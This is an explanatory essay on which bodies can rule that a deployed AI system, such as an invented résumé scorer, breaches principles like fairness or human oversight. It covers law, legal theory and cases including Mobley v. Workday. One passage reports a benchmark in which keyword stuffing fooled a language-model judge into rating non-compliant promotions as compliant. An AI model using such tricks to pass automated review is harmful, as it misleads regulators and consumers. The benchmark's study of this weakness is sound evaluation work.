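# Who decides whether a deployed AI model breaches an ethics principle

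## What it means to judge one AI model against a broad principle

Many governments, companies and international organisations have adopted ethics principles for artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known sets overlap heavily. They all include fairness, transparency (people can learn how a system reaches its results) and human oversight (people stay in control of the system).

Almost everyone can agree that AI should be fair, but it is much harder to judge whether a particular résumé-scoring model is fair as one employer uses it this year. Two people who accept the principle can reach opposite answers. If the model is judged unfair, the employer may have to stop using it, and rejected applicants may have a claim for compensation. So it matters who has the authority to decide, and on what evidence.

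### A résumé-scoring model

In an invented example, a logistics company hires warehouse supervisors in Europe and the United States. In 2026 it receives 2,000 applications and runs them through software bought from an outside vendor. The software contains a model that the vendor trained on the résumés and later job ratings of people its earlier customers had hired. The model scores each new résumé from 0 to 100. The software sorts the applicants by score, and the company's recruiters read from the top of the list, usually stopping around the 200th name.

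One applicant spent four years at home with her children before applying. Her résumé scores 41, and she gets no reply. She suspects that the model gives lower scores to people with gaps in employment, which would affect women more often than men, but she has never seen her score and does not know how the vendor built the model.

The vendor's brochure describes the product as fair, and the logistics company's published AI policy uses the same word. Both companies may be sincere, but neither document helps her much. She needs someone other than the vendor and the employer to compare the software with a rule and reach a conclusion that those two cannot simply ignore.

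### Where the principles come from

Much of the wording in company policies like this one draws on three international texts. The first that governments adopted was the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's Council revised it in 2023, to update the definition of an AI system, and again in May 2024. The text contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for national policy. Fairness appears in a list of values, between diversity and social justice, without a definition. Under the transparency principle, which is close to what the rejected applicant wants, the people who build and run AI should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", partly so that people harmed by a system can challenge its output.

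She cannot enforce it, though, because an OECD recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding. Governments are only expected to do their best to follow it. An OECD committee reports to the Council on how countries are carrying out the Recommendation, with the next report due within five years of the latest revision and later ones at least every ten years. These reports cover national policy, and the process has no procedure for complaints about a particular product.

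The General Conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. According to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, all 193 member states took part in the adoption. The General Conference only recommended that they apply the text "on a voluntary basis".

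The UNESCO Recommendation has the most ambitious enforcement provisions of the three texts. Under its fairness principle, people should have an effective remedy against discrimination and biased algorithmic decisions. Member states should investigate and redress the harm that AI systems cause, and consider certification schemes. They should also help develop international standards with measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency, so that somebody can determine whether a system complies. UNESCO's own role is to supply methods for assessing the ethical impact of AI and a country's readiness for it, and to collect information about policies. A state that followed all these recommendations would have institutions able to rule on the résumé scorer, but the Recommendation itself doesn't create any.

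A High-Level Expert Group set up by the European Commission, rather than governments, wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and it received more than 500 comments on its first draft. The guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and break this down into seven requirements, one of which is "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". The group later turned the requirements into a questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike the OECD principles, the questionnaire concerns one system at a time, but it is a self-evaluation, so the logistics company would be filling it in about its own software.

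Chatham House, a policy institute in London, has pointed out that many sets of AI principles have no provision for remedy. Where they include "accountability", the word often refers to impact assessments, audits or oversight, not to putting things right for the person harmed. The UNESCO text is an exception on paper, since it calls for remedies. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, observes that most efforts to govern AI around the world consist of ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, and that the EU chose binding rules instead. Anyone who wants a ruling on a particular model therefore has to go to a body whose authority comes from outside the principles.

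### Principle, specification and finding

A *principle* here means a broad value statement, such as "AI should be fair", that leaves open what would count as a breach. In hiring, fairness could refer to how often women reach the interview stage, how accurate the scores are for different groups, or whether an employment gap is a good reason to reject an applicant.

*Specification* is the step that narrows a principle into something a person can apply to a case, such as a duty, a criterion, a measure or a threshold. For the résumé scorer, one possible specification is that an employer may not use a selection method that puts women at a disadvantage unless it has sufficient justification. This leaves open how large the disadvantage must be and what would justify it, but it gives two sides something definite to argue about. Legislators do some of this work, and standards committees, regulators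 and judges do much of the rest, sometimes while deciding a case.

A *finding* is a reasoned statement by an authorised body that a particular system or organisation did or did not meet a requirement. For example, an authorised body makes a finding when it states that a company's use of scoring software in its 2026 recruitment round broke the rule on sex discrimination, and gives its reasons. "Hiring software is biased" is not a finding, because it is not about a particular system.

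The condition about authority means that evidence alone does not settle a dispute. Suppose a journalist tests the software on 500 pairs of résumés that are identical except for a four-year gap, and shows that the gap lowers an applicant's score by 20 points on average. This may be very good evidence, but it does not settle anything between the applicant and the employer until an authorised body accepts it. The same is true of the vendor's own test report. Bodies differ in how convincing the evidence must be and in which side loses if a fact is not proved.

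### Model, system, provider and deployer

The law distinguishes an AI model from the system built around it. The *model* is the trained component, which in the example is the part that turns a résumé into a number. The *system* is the product around it, including the upload page, the sorted list, any cut-off, the instructions to recruiters and the recruiters' own role. People who complain that "the model" is unfair usually mean the whole product, and often the way the employer uses it as well. The explanatory paragraphs at the front of the EU AI Act, available in *AI Act Documents*, make a similar distinction, treating a model as an essential component that becomes a system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added.

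The boundary between an AI model and an AI system is not fully settled. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and closely related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and its related terms, and many of the model definitions said only how a model relates to a system. For today's neural networks, they propose that the model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them, and that everything else belongs to the system. The original AI Act's list of 68 definitions, which the European Commission reproduces in *Article 3* of its online guide, includes "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" on its own.

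The same list distinguishes two roles that recur in almost every dispute. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A *deployer* uses a system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the logistics company is the deployer. If the company had commissioned the software and run it under its own name, it would have been both. The applicant is neither, and she usually has less information than anyone else involved.

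### Five kinds of body

Five kinds of institution can produce a formal statement that bears on whether the résumé scorer is fair. They differ in what they issue.

| Kind of body | What it issues | What this might be for the résumé scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies and certifiers | A standard or a certificate | A certificate that the vendor's testing process follows a published standard |
| Audit firms | An audit opinion | A conclusion that the scores met stated criteria on the data the firm examined |
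| Ombudsmen and equality bodies | A recommendation | Advice to the employer, after a complaint, to stop penalising employment gaps |
| Regulators | An administrative decision | An order to change how the company handles applicants' data, perhaps with a fine |
| Courts | A judgment | A ruling that the employer discriminated against the applicant, with compensation |

A standards body writes general criteria but leaves it to certifiers to examine individual products. Under the AI Act, a conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and a notified body is an outside organisation that a state has designated to carry out such assessments. An audit firm also compares a system or a company with stated criteria, and it specifies the degree of assurance behind its conclusion. The client often chooses or at least agrees to the criteria,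 so readers of an audit opinion need to know what they were.

Ombudsmen mostly handle complaints about public authorities, so they normally could not take a complaint about the logistics company. The applicant would more likely go to an equality body, a public institution that handles discrimination complaints. Its opinions often do not bind the employer.

Regulators can usually compel companies to act. Several may have an interest in the same software, such as a data protection authority and the national market surveillance authority that supervises AI products under the AI Act. For some systems, the European Commission's AI Office supervises instead of the market surveillance authority. A company that disagrees with a regulator's decision can generally challenge it in court. Courts also hear claims that people bring directly, and they can review the work of most of the other bodies.

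Chatham House also counts companies' own grievance procedures as a possible source of remedy. These can be quick, and some applicants will have their résumés reviewed again. But the employer is judging itself, and the result is not a finding in the sense above.

Several of these bodies can assess the same software and reach different results. The vendor could hold a valid certificate for its testing process while its customer loses a discrimination case. That doesn't necessarily mean anybody made a mistake, because the certifier and the judge applied different requirements.

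### The laws behind the findings

Binding findings need a legal rule, and four bodies of law supply most of the rules that matter here.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It covers almost any handling of information about identifiable people, including scoring their résumés. It also includes specific protections against solely automated decisions, which are made without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, with fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

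Equality law includes the EU's equality directives and the national laws that implement them, the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 and, for employment in the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers may not treat people worse because of characteristics such as sex or race. They can also be liable for disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Europe, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. These rules are much older than scoring models, but they apply to a model used to select staff as they do to other selection methods.

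US consumer protection law starts from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Commission enforces it, and the states have similar laws. In the example, the vendor's brochure is the obvious target, because a false claim that a product is fair can be deceptive even if no one has proved discrimination.

The EU AI Act is the only one of the four written specifically for AI. It has been in force since August 2024, but its parts begin to apply on different dates. It bans a few practices and places many duties on providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives systems that assess whether somebody can get a certain job as an example of high risk, and the résumé scorer is such a system.

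These high-risk duties are not yet in application. For uses such as hiring they were due to start on 2 August 2026, until the legislature postponed them by means of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The recitals give the reasons: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. The new dates are:

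- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Cobalt, a law firm, names recruitment, creditworthiness, education, law enforcement and border control among them.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists several changes in the amendment besides delays, including new prohibitions, a larger enforcement role for the AI Office and a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. The wider legal basis could help the logistics company. As a deployer, it may now process sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity to check the scores for bias, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

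In December 2026, no authority can find the résumé scorer in breach of the high-risk duties because they do not apply yet, though the GDPR, equality law and consumer law do. The scorer may stay outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027. Under the transitional rule in the European Union's amendment, a high-risk system that was on the market before that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) A vendor that retrains its model every few months may well make such a change eventually, but a regulator or court may have to decide how much retraining counts as significant.

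## How a principle becomes a test that a model can fail

Ethics principles leave much more open to interpretation than the word "significantly" does in the AI Act's transitional rule. Before anyone can conclude that a system fails on "human oversight", somebody has to turn the phrase into a legal duty, set a criterion for meeting that duty, decide what to count, and choose the number at which a system fails. Usually no single body does all of this.

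### Human oversight, link by link

Suppose the logistics company's recruiters read the 200 highest-scoring résumés, invite 40 of those applicants to interview and reject the other 160. No recruiter opens the remaining 1,800 résumés, which include the one that scored 41. The table shows how the principle of human oversight becomes a test for this recruitment round. The last two entries in the middle column are invented, because EU law contains no measure or threshold for this.

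| Link | Content for the résumé scorer | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | People stay in control of AI systems | Governments and expert groups, in non-binding texts |
| Legal duty | No solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, apart from listed exceptions | The EU legislature, in the GDPR |
| Criterion | Someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome considers the relevant data | Data protection authorities, in guidelines; the EU's Court of Justice if a case reaches it |
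| Measure | Share of rejected applicants whose résumé a recruiter opened | Often the employer or its auditor, or an investigator after a complaint |
| Threshold | At least 95% | Often nobody until a regulator or court decides a case |

The AI Act will add a second duty, human oversight, for hiring systems in December 2027. Providers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and deployers will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The text again sets no numerical threshold, though a technical standard may later supply some of the detail.

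The criterion in the table comes from guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities issued jointly in 2018 to rule out token involvement. The guidelines don't specify what an investigator should count. The company could count the 40 invitations, all of which a recruiter approved (100%). The rejected applicant would rather count the 1,960 rejections, for which recruiters opened 160 résumés (about 8%). Both figures are correct, and the choice between them probably settles the dispute, since any serious threshold would fall between 8% and 100%.

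### Why lawmakers leave choices open

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that better drafting could reduce uncertainty about what a rule covers but not eliminate it. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles. But a child's electric toy car shares only some of their features, and the word "vehicle" does not settle whether the ban covers it. Hart called this feature of general language *open texture*. General terms have clear cases, but they also have borderline cases where whoever applies the rule has to choose.

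Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot write rules that have no borderline cases. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not settled their aims for cases they did not imagine. If they ban vehicles from a park without thinking of a child's toy car, they have not decided how much quiet they would give up for the child's enjoyment. Both reasons apply to rules about scoring software. A legislator who wrote "human involvement" with a single loan officer in mind had not decided whether the phrase covers a recruiter who reads one résumé in ten.

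According to Hart, legal systems can handle very general requirements in at least two ways. A legislature may require something like a "fair rate" for an industry and leave a specialist body to work out what that means before anyone faces a sanction. Or it may require "reasonable care" and let courts decide afterwards whether someone took it, so people may learn what the law demanded only after breaking it.

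Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed this choice of timing in economic terms. A *rule* has its content before people act, while a *standard* (not a technical standard) gets its content afterwards, from whoever judges the conduct. Rules usually take more work to write. Standards take more work to use, because each company has to predict what a judge will require and each judge has to work it out. People are also more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires.

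A rule for the résumé scorer might be that a recruiter must spend two minutes on every résumé before rejecting it. The company could easily work out the time needed: 1,800 unread résumés would take 60 hours. But some of those hours would go to applicants who plainly lack a required licence, and a bored recruiter could open a file for two minutes without reading it. Kaplow discusses both problems, rules that cover too much or too little. With thousands of employers using similar software, writing a rule once may still take less work than arguing about "meaningful" every time, though this may not hold for a rare or fast-changing use.

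Hart and Kaplow deal with when somebody fills in the content, while the philosopher Henry Richardson worked on how to do it well. In his 1990 account, people specify a norm by adding clauses about who must do what, to whom, when, where, why and by what means. The new version has to keep the force of the old one, and it should fit as well as possible with the deliberators' other commitments. *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation in decisions on participation* (van der Wilt, Grutters and colleagues, 2018) quotes and applies this account.

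Van der Wilt and colleagues apply this method to whether drug companies should have included premenopausal women in trials of new blood thinners, given a suspected higher risk of bleeding. They start from the norm that the benefit of taking part should outweigh the harm for each participant, which supports excluding the women. They then consider that some patients may want to help future patients, so they limit the norm to participants who are *not* altruistically motivated, and it now supports including the women. Anyone can see and contest this reasoning, which is a real advantage over a committee announcing that it has "balanced" the values. But one added clause reversed the conclusion, and the method does not generate that clause. Van der Wilt and colleagues leave it to those directly involved to accept or reject it.

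### Does the specifier decide the case?

These ideas support an argument about authority:

1. A principle such as human oversight allows several specifications that contradict each other.
2. Facts about the model and its use cannot show which specification is correct.
3. Whoever picks the specification therefore partly decides the case.
4. Deciding a case that binds other people takes legitimate authority, so picking the specification does too.

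Medical ethics, where people have worked with broad principles for decades, offers good support for the first premise. In *Toward a Global Bioethics*, Annoni (2025) argues that two groups can specify the same norm in conflicting ways and both remain faithful to it. Annoni also argues that a thin principle can win agreement nearly everywhere but gives little guidance, while each detail that makes it more useful gives somebody a reason to reject it.

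Some cases are clear. If the logistics company sent out automatic rejections and no employee could see or change a score, it would fail any defensible reading of human oversight. Reaching that verdict requires no contested choice, so the argument does not apply. Hart accepted that such extremes exist, even for a phrase like "fair rate", but did not expect many to arise in practice. The same is probably true of AI, because a company with competent lawyers will put a person somewhere in the process, and that is enough to make the breach disputable.

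The core may also depend on judgement more than it seems to. In 1958 Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, replied to an earlier version of Hart's view with the example of local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the ban covers this one until one asks what the ban is for. Even easy cases therefore depend on a shared sense of purpose, but they are not all contestable, since nobody would argue about most trucks.

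The first premise therefore needs narrowing to cases where the plausible specifications give different results. A regulator can check this by applying each specification to the facts. If the system fails under all of them, the choice of specification made no difference, and the finding is hard to challenge on that ground.

The second premise is too strong if it means that facts are irrelevant. They can rule specifications out. Suppose an experiment showed that recruiters who spend ten seconds on a résumé almost never notice a scoring error. Then a test that counts a ten-second glance as oversight fails on its own terms, assuming that the point of oversight is to catch errors. Someone who thinks the point is respect for the applicant would want to know something else, such as whether a recruiter read her explanation of the gap. Evidence reduces the number of options, but people first have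 to agree on what it is evidence for. (Fairness has the same difficulty in a sharper form, because there are rival measures that one model often cannot satisfy together.)

The third premise includes the word "partly" because a company can win the argument about the test and still lose on the evidence. The specifier's influence also depends on timing. A committee that sets a threshold in advance for all hiring software doesn't know which vendors will miss it, while a judge who sets one during a lawsuit does. This is one reason judges have to explain their rulings and tie them to earlier decisions.

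The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because one could hold that specification is technical work for which expertise is enough. That is nearly right for some links, such as deciding how to sample recruitment files. It is much less convincing for the choice between counting invitations and counting rejections, which is about whose interests the oversight serves. *Moral Reasoning*, Richardson's later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats making a principle more specific as one way of revising it. If so, agreement to the principle cannot automatically count as agreement to the revision.

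Procedure can supply some of the missing legitimacy. Annoni describes how the World Medical Association spent four years revising its international code of ethics, which includes a duty to respect each patient's informed consent, and adopted it unanimously in 2022. Unanimity is impressive for a code with real content, but Annoni still finds that the code lacks political legitimacy. How much authority someone needs to specify a principle presumably depends on the consequences. A company can choose a strict test for its own internal review without anyone's permission, because the test binds nobody else.

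### What medicine has and AI lacks

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, made the best-known case against relying on principles. By then at least 84 initiatives had published some, and they resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Mittelstadt argued that these work in medicine because of four things around them that AI development doesn't have:

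- **Common aims and fiduciary duties.** Doctors owe loyalty to the patient. AI developers work mostly for companies whose main duties are to shareholders, and the person a system scores is often not even the customer.
- **A professional history.** Medicine revised its codes after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. There is no comparably detailed account of what a good AI developer does.
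- **Proven methods for translating principles into practice.** Hospitals have ethics committees, licensing boards and a stock of earlier cases.
- **Legal and professional accountability.** A doctor can lose the right to practise.

Mittelstadt argues that each step from a principle to more specific requirements involves a new value judgement and needs its own justification, and that wide agreement on the principle does not extend to the requirements derived from it. Seger defends principles in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, but largely concedes this point and finds that they do not work well as a starting point for explicit rules.

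Later enforcement partly addresses this by showing that accountability does not have to come through a profession. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, without needing a licensing board for programmers. Decided cases also give anyone who later has to make a principle specific something to work from, as they do in medicine. In 2019, Mittelstadt thought data protection law had a variable and limited effect on AI, but there is now more law and more practice in applying it.

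Enforcement has done much less for the first item on the list. Regulators can punish a developer for harming people without making it loyal to them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) treats fiduciary duties for developers as still only a proposal, and warns that companies might adopt the language without removing the conflict between profit and users' welfare.

### When a company writes its own test

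A company sometimes specifies what a principle requires of its product, in an advertisement or a published policy. This makes a regulator's job easier, because the regulator can hold the company to its own words without first deciding what an ethical product would look like.

In the United States, the usual tool is deception law. Under the Federal Trade Commission's policy since 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. A specific claim such as "Our software scores men and women within two points of each other" is easier to challenge than "Our software is fair", which is vague, although context can give it a more definite meaning.

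Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' records for hospital staff. It made a definite claim about the software's accuracy, advertising a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or under one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as fact. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals, and announced a settlement in September 2024 under the state's deceptive trade practices law.

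A claim like that needs a lot of evidence. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. They would also need to define "severe", and a definition that excluded enough errors could make almost any figure true.

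In the settlement, Pieces agreed that when it advertises such figures, it will disclose what they mean and how it calculated them. It denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. No court tested the allegation, so the case produced no finding in the sense used here and did not establish how accurate the software was.

Tests of this kind may lead the law to reward vagueness, because a company that promises nothing specific has little to break. California tried to deal with this for the largest AI developers in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those of more than 50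 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about compliance.

The legislature thus set the duty and left developers to decide much of the rest. Each developer describes the thresholds at which it treats a model's capabilities as dangerous. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Act therefore requires developers to make commitments but doesn't ensure that those commitments are strong, so a developer with a lax framework may comply easily while a stricter competitor breaks its own rules. The Act does not help the rejected applicant, because it does not count discrimination in hiring as a catastrophic risk.

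### Handing the step to a machine

Some researchers have tried to automate the steps from an ethical norm to a verdict on whether a system has breached it. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) sets out nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. Each rule has a default and a series of exceptions, with later exceptions overriding earlier ones. Under one rule, the default is that the robot greets a patient who is ready and starts the training session. If the patient cares about privacy, it closes the door first. If the room is too warm, it asks permission to keep the door open, and if the patient refuses, it closes the door and calls a nurse instead of starting.

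A separate program monitors the sensor data while the robot works, checks which conditions hold, and overrides the robot's planned actions when a rule requires a different action. It worked in simulation and on a real robot, with negligible delay. In the code, "too warm" means 26 degrees Celsius or more. Applying the principles of privacy and avoiding harm therefore depends on a number that the researchers chose, and a program that applies it correctly won't count a room at 24 degrees as too warm, even if the patient feels faint.

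De Sanctis and colleagues drew up the rules themselves, revised them with outside experts, and recorded which principle gives way to which in each exception, so their choices are unusually easy to inspect. But they count the robot's situation as ethically acceptable whenever no rule is triggered. This assumes that the rules are complete, and they acknowledge that gaps could let unacceptable behaviour through. Hart's reasons for open texture suggest that there will be gaps. Furlan's *Principlism uncodifiability and the problem of specification* discusses a similar challenge within ethics, that no set of rules can fully capture what principles require.

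The alternative is to skip the rules and ask a language model whether a text or product complies with the principle. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested this in August 2026 on 168 synthetic cases about cryptoasset advertising. It used two principles from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms: a promotion must be "fair, clear and not misleading", and firms must deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The main judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

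| Result for the main judge | Fair, clear and not misleading | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary cases | 96% | 74% |
| Accuracy after keyword stuffing | 92% | 27% |
| Agreement with a second model, ordinary cases | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Agreement with a second model, after keyword stuffing | 0.57 | 0.16 |

The agreement scores are Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *Keyword stuffing* means adding phrases that sound compliant, such as a statement that the client can absorb a total loss, to a non-compliant promotion. On the good-outcomes principle, the judge rated most of these promotions as compliant and did much worse than random guessing.

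Its stated confidence was also unreliable, differing from its actual accuracy by 22 to 27 percentage points on average. Sarkar fitted a statistical correction on 20 of the cases, which reduced the gap to between 4 and 10 points. A regulator could therefore make some use of the confidence figures, but only if it had correctly labelled cases to correct them against.

Sarkar takes the low agreement after keyword stuffing as evidence that the fault lies in the model, not in the test cases. That is plausible, but two judges might also disagree because the added phrases made the cases harder to classify. The unaltered cases are better evidence of how well each principle is specified, and on those the two models still agreed far less about "good outcomes" than about "fair, clear and not misleading". Newer and stronger models may well be harder to fool, but it is less clear that they would agree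 on what a good outcome is.

Sarkar wrote the scoring criteria and chose the intended verdict for each case before gpt-oss-120b generated the text, and no outside expert checked the labels. An accuracy score of 96% therefore means that the judge nearly always agreed with Sarkar's reading of the FCA's principle. Sarkar discloses this and says that applying the method to other fields, including the AI Act, depends on regulators taking the lead in choosing the examples that define compliance.

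## What is being judged: the model, the product or its use

Even when everyone accepts a test, somebody has to decide what to apply it to. When the rejected applicant says that "this model is unfair", she could mean at least five things:

- The weights (the numbers that training produced) lower the score of anyone with a gap in employment.
- One version of the model did this, perhaps a version that the vendor has since replaced.
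- The product around the model is at fault, because it sorts applicants into a list and makes it easy to stop reading after 200 names.
- The logistics company used the product badly in its 2026 recruitment round.
- One of the two companies behaved badly, for instance by never checking whether women score lower than men.

Any one of these can be true without the others. A penalty for gaps does little harm at a company whose recruiters read every résumé carefully, and a company that never checks anything may still hire fairly by luck. They also require different evidence, since someone has to run the model to show what the weights do, while emails and test records may be enough to show that nobody checked.

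### What each law attaches its duties to

| Law | Who has the duty | What the duty concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Equality law | Mainly the employer | A selection practice and its effect on a protected group |
| GDPR | Mainly the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data | The handling of people's data, including solely automated decisions |
| AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027 for hiring) | Provider and deployer | The system's design and documentation, then its use |
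| AI Act, general-purpose model rules | The model's provider | The model itself and, for the most capable models, how the provider manages large-scale risks |

Only the last row covers models themselves, and only those that can do a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. It does not cover a model that only scores résumés. Under equality law, a judge would look at the practice of reading from the top of the list and how it affected women's chances. The model's weights would help explain that effect.

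Under the GDPR, one company can have different roles for different uses of the same résumé. The logistics company is normally the controller for the scoring, and the vendor acts on its instructions. If the vendor also keeps the résumés to train its next model for its own purposes, it is normally the controller for that training.

### One model, two employers

Suppose two employers use the same model to score job applicants. Each gets applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the scores come out the same at both. The first employer rejects everyone who scores below 20, which removes 3% of the women and 2% of the men, and its recruiters read the remaining applications. The second interviews only people who score above 80, which is 5% of the women and 10% of the men. The model is the same, but women are almost as likely as men to reach a recruiter at the first employer and half as likely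 to get an interview at the second.

A court could easily rule against the second employer alone. The jobs may also differ, and a four-year gap might be a good reason to reject someone for a job that requires recent practice but a poor reason to reject them for a job supervising a warehouse. The claim that the model discriminates is therefore incomplete without a description of where and how an employer uses it.

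This is also the main reason for auditing AI where people use it. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) compares what an auditor can learn about five ethical principles from the developer's governance, the underlying model, and the application built on it. For justice, the auditor can review the developer's policies on reducing bias and test the model with hypothetical scenarios, but can measure effects on actual groups only in the application. Similarly, for explicability, the developer has documents, the model is largely opaque, and the application can keep logs that let someone trace a decision.

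Pinacho-Davidson also separates the *severity* of a model's bad behaviour, which testers can estimate without knowing who will use the model, from the *risk*, which depends on the users and the setting. The comparison is an argument rather than a measurement, and it rests partly on the fact that a business that rents a model usually cannot make the developer open its files. That is a good reason for auditors to start with the application, but it doesn't show that the application's owner is at fault.

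An audit of one application can also be too small to detect a fault. Suppose half of the logistics company's 2,000 applicants are women, and the 200 résumés its recruiters read come from 93 women and 107 men. A gap like this would often arise by chance. If 100 employers of the same size had the same result, the totals would be 9,300 women and 10,700 men, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Only the vendor, or somebody with the vendor's data, could see this. Pooling the data can also hide disparities, since opposite disparities at two employers cancel out. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit in aggregate while systematically screening out some groups.

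### Mobley v. Workday: suing the vendor

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, a supplier of human-resources software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

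US federal equality laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. Judge Rita Lin ruled on this in July 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, since Mobley had found the jobs himself, but held that it could be liable as the employers' *agent*. Her reasoning went roughly as follows:

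1. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. A company becomes an agent in this sense when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform.
3. Rejecting applicants and choosing who advances is such a function.
4. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed this function to Workday's tools.

Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job. But she did not treat every software company as an agent. If an employer sorts people by date of birth in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

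The order also contains a hypothetical that supports the theory. A vendor secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know that it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so without the agent theory, apparently nobody would be liable for it. The employers could still face disparate impact claims, though, which do not require intent. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had also argued that Workday was an agent, according to *Workday AI bias suit suggests hiring lessons for employers*.

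Workday also objected that its tools vary between employers. Lin thought it plausible that the tools shared a component that discriminated, and she compared Mobley's rejections to 100 similar applicants all failing at one employer. The comparison is imperfect because one person's 100 applications share a work history, and an ordinary weakness in it could also lead to 100 rejections. The comparison was enough in 2024 because a judge at that stage takes the allegations as true and asks only whether they are plausible. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because being aware of a harmful effect is not the same as intending it.

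The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let the age claim go forward as a collective action on 16 May 2025. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". A person qualifies if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in this period.

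One tool, Candidate Skills Match, labels applicants "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The definition did not settle which of these labels count as a recommendation, so Lin told the two sides to negotiate that.

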